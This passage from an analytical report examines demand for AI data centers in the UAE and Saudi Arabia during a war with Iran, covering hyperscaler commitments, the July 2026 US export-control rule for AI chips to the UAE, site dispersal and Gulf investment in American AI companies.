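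Oracle is still adding data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Cisco seems to have announced nothing new about the campus since the war began.

### How much demand the promises represent

| Company | Promise | Made | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028 | During the war | Public promise with no minimum |
| Amazon | Saudi cloud region in December 2026 | Before the war | On schedule, by Amazon's account |
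| Microsoft | Saudi cloud region in November 2026 | Date set during the war | Apparently not open by November 28 |
| Microsoft | $7.9 billion in the UAE, 2026–2029 | Before the war | Spending plan, after $7.3 billion in earlier spending |
| OpenAI | 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus | Before the war | No lease as of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Five years of selling its models with Inception42 | During the war | Signed, with no known amount of computing |

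American companies still want customers in the Gulf. Much of what they sell there is ordinary cloud computing for banks, hospitals and government offices. Many of these customers have to keep their data in the country, so they can't easily buy the same service from Europe, and their demand can continue through a war. Google's cloud region in Dammam and Oracle's two regions in Saudi Arabia were still running in late November, according to iFynx.

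Demand for gigawatts of AI computing is different because most of that work could run elsewhere. Only two promises made since the war began have a publicly known size. Amazon has promised 50 MW, and Humain is adding 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. That customer could be Amazon, so these may be the same 50 MW. Together the promises total at most 100 MW, less than 1% of the 11 GW that Humain and the Abu Dhabi campus have announced.

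The true figure may well be higher, because companies often keep such contracts secret. Khazna said in September that customers' demand had not slowed, but it didn't name the customers or say how much they had reserved. Companies also don't have to announce a decision to wait, so the absence of public withdrawals is weak evidence that everyone is staying.

Just Security reported signs of weak demand by July. Most new Gulf deals were for applying existing AI, such as the banking tools G42 is developing with Spain's Santander, and few were for training the most advanced models. The UAE's AI minister said the country was expanding in a measured way and would not build "blindly" ahead of demand. If the government holds to that, it may build the later gigawatts only as it finds tenants. Spreading the data centers across several sites would make that easier, because the government could stop after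 any one of them.

The best evidence of demand would be a long-term lease that requires a company to pay for several hundred megawatts whether or not it uses them. No hyperscaler has announced such a lease for the 4 GW that may move.

### Who may buy chips

Until July 2026, every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE needed a license from the US Commerce Department. Approvals were slow, partly because officials disagreed about whether the UAE could be trusted with the technology. G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year. According to Just Security, the department allowed it about a third of that number in November 2025, with security and reporting requirements, reportedly after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges.

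Essaid reported that the UAE's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips arrived on May 8, 2026, almost a year after the campus was unveiled. The size of the shipment is not public. It was presumably the first for Emirati buyers, because Microsoft was already importing advanced chips under its own licenses in 2025. Those licenses covered computing power equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, less than a tenth of what is planned for the campus's first 200 MW.

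A new rule took effect on July 10. Some press accounts gave the impression that the UAE no longer needed licenses, but Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) stresses that the rule only widens access to exceptions. Under the text, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains, these buyers can import advanced chips without a license:

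- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries

The final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on this list. Other companies still need a license, but they can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The department also intends to look favorably on license applications that involve MGX.

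Sellers still have to screen the parties, make sure that the chips are not for a prohibited use, and keep records, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains. But approved buyers no longer have to accept the special conditions that came with individual licenses, which, according to Just Security, had limited Chinese customers' remote use of chips in the UAE. Washington has therefore given up much of its direct control and now relies on the companies on the list and on the Emirati government's promise to prevent diversion.

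The Commerce Department eased export controls for the UAE partly because the country supported the American campaign against Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The war thus made it easier to import AI chips into the UAE, although it also made the country a more dangerous place to keep them.

### Chips for several sites

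Splitting the campus should not make the new rule much harder to satisfy, because Washington approves companies rather than sites. The rule lists no addresses for G42 or Core42, so G42 would need no additional approvals to own chips at eight sites instead of one. Khazna is not on the approved list, but it can build the sites as long as the chips go to G42 or an approved tenant and only approved companies operate them.

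Having different owners could complicate chip imports. Aleria was not among the approved companies in July, so it would have needed a license or a separate approval. The mountain sites for sensitive data raise a similar issue, because the armed forces are allowed to import chips for their own use, but a contractor running the site for them is not unless it is also on the list of approved companies.

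More sites would also be harder to supervise. Each would need guards, trusted staff and accurate records of its chips, and American officials checking for smuggling would have to visit eight places. The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE for this work. The extra supervision would be a small burden on both governments compared with the cost of extra substations.

The April 2027 deadline is a bigger problem for dispersal. These buildings take about a year and a half to build, so even a site G42 started in September 2026 would need its chips around spring 2028, a year after the approval expires. To keep the approval, G42 must become an American company by the deadline or apply to Washington again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and the company's early talks about selling a majority stake fit that promise.

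The American companies' approvals have no expiry date. If G42 lost its own approval, Oracle or Microsoft could still install chips in G42's buildings, provided G42 didn't use the chips itself. The UAE would then depend on American tenants for chips as well as rent.

Washington could also change its policy, and a company that plans to use a data center for ten or fifteen years has to consider more than one American president. Just Security says the new rule may be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or a new administration takes over. It also says political scrutiny is likely because Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff.

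### Divided investors

Foreign investors disagree about the Gulf more than local ones do. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that some were "going ahead almost as intensely as before", while others preferred to wait and see. He gave no numbers to show which group has more money.

Some investors are treating the war as an opportunity. One large private equity group told Bloomberg that it expected demand for Gulf data centers to keep growing and was looking for some to buy now and resell at higher prices. Its interest shows that at least one experienced investor expects the region to recover, and such buyers can help owners who need cash. But they mostly want existing data centers, so they do less for a project that still has to build 4 GW.

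The length of the war may matter more than any single strike. Sebastian Sons, a researcher at the German think tank CARPO, told DW in June, during the ceasefire, that the UAE would suffer significant damage only if the conflict dragged on and the country failed to adapt its business model. By December the war had lasted nine months, and investors who had chosen to wait still had good reason to do so.

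Companies need staff as well as money, and much of the UAE's workforce can leave. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than 50% in Saudi Arabia and more than 90% in Israel. People who moved to Abu Dhabi for a safe and well-paid job have fewer ties to keep them there during a war. A data center needs few AI researchers to run, so their departure would threaten the UAE's wider plans for an AI industry more than it would threaten the campus.

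### Gulf money in American AI companies

American companies also have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the Gulf. State-backed investors from the region are major funders of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, Bloomberg reported, and the largest AI companies continue to need more money. In November, regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The upper figure is as much as the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus costs.

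Reports of those talks came within a day of OpenAI's Abu Dhabi agreements. No published evidence shows that one depended on the other, but a company asking a government's funds for billions has reason to please that government.

The Gulf states' investments in OpenAI give them limited power over where data centers are built. Their funds can refuse to join the next fundraising round, but they cannot easily withdraw money they have already invested, and anything that hurts OpenAI also lowers the value of their shares. The funds also profit from OpenAI's growth wherever its computers are.

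OpenAI can show goodwill more cheaply than by renting a gigawatt of data center capacity within range of Iranian missiles. The November agreements bring its models to Emirati ministries, schools and companies while putting very little of its own money at risk. Gulf investment is therefore a good reason to expect OpenAI to keep doing business in Abu Dhabi, but not to expect it to fill the campus.
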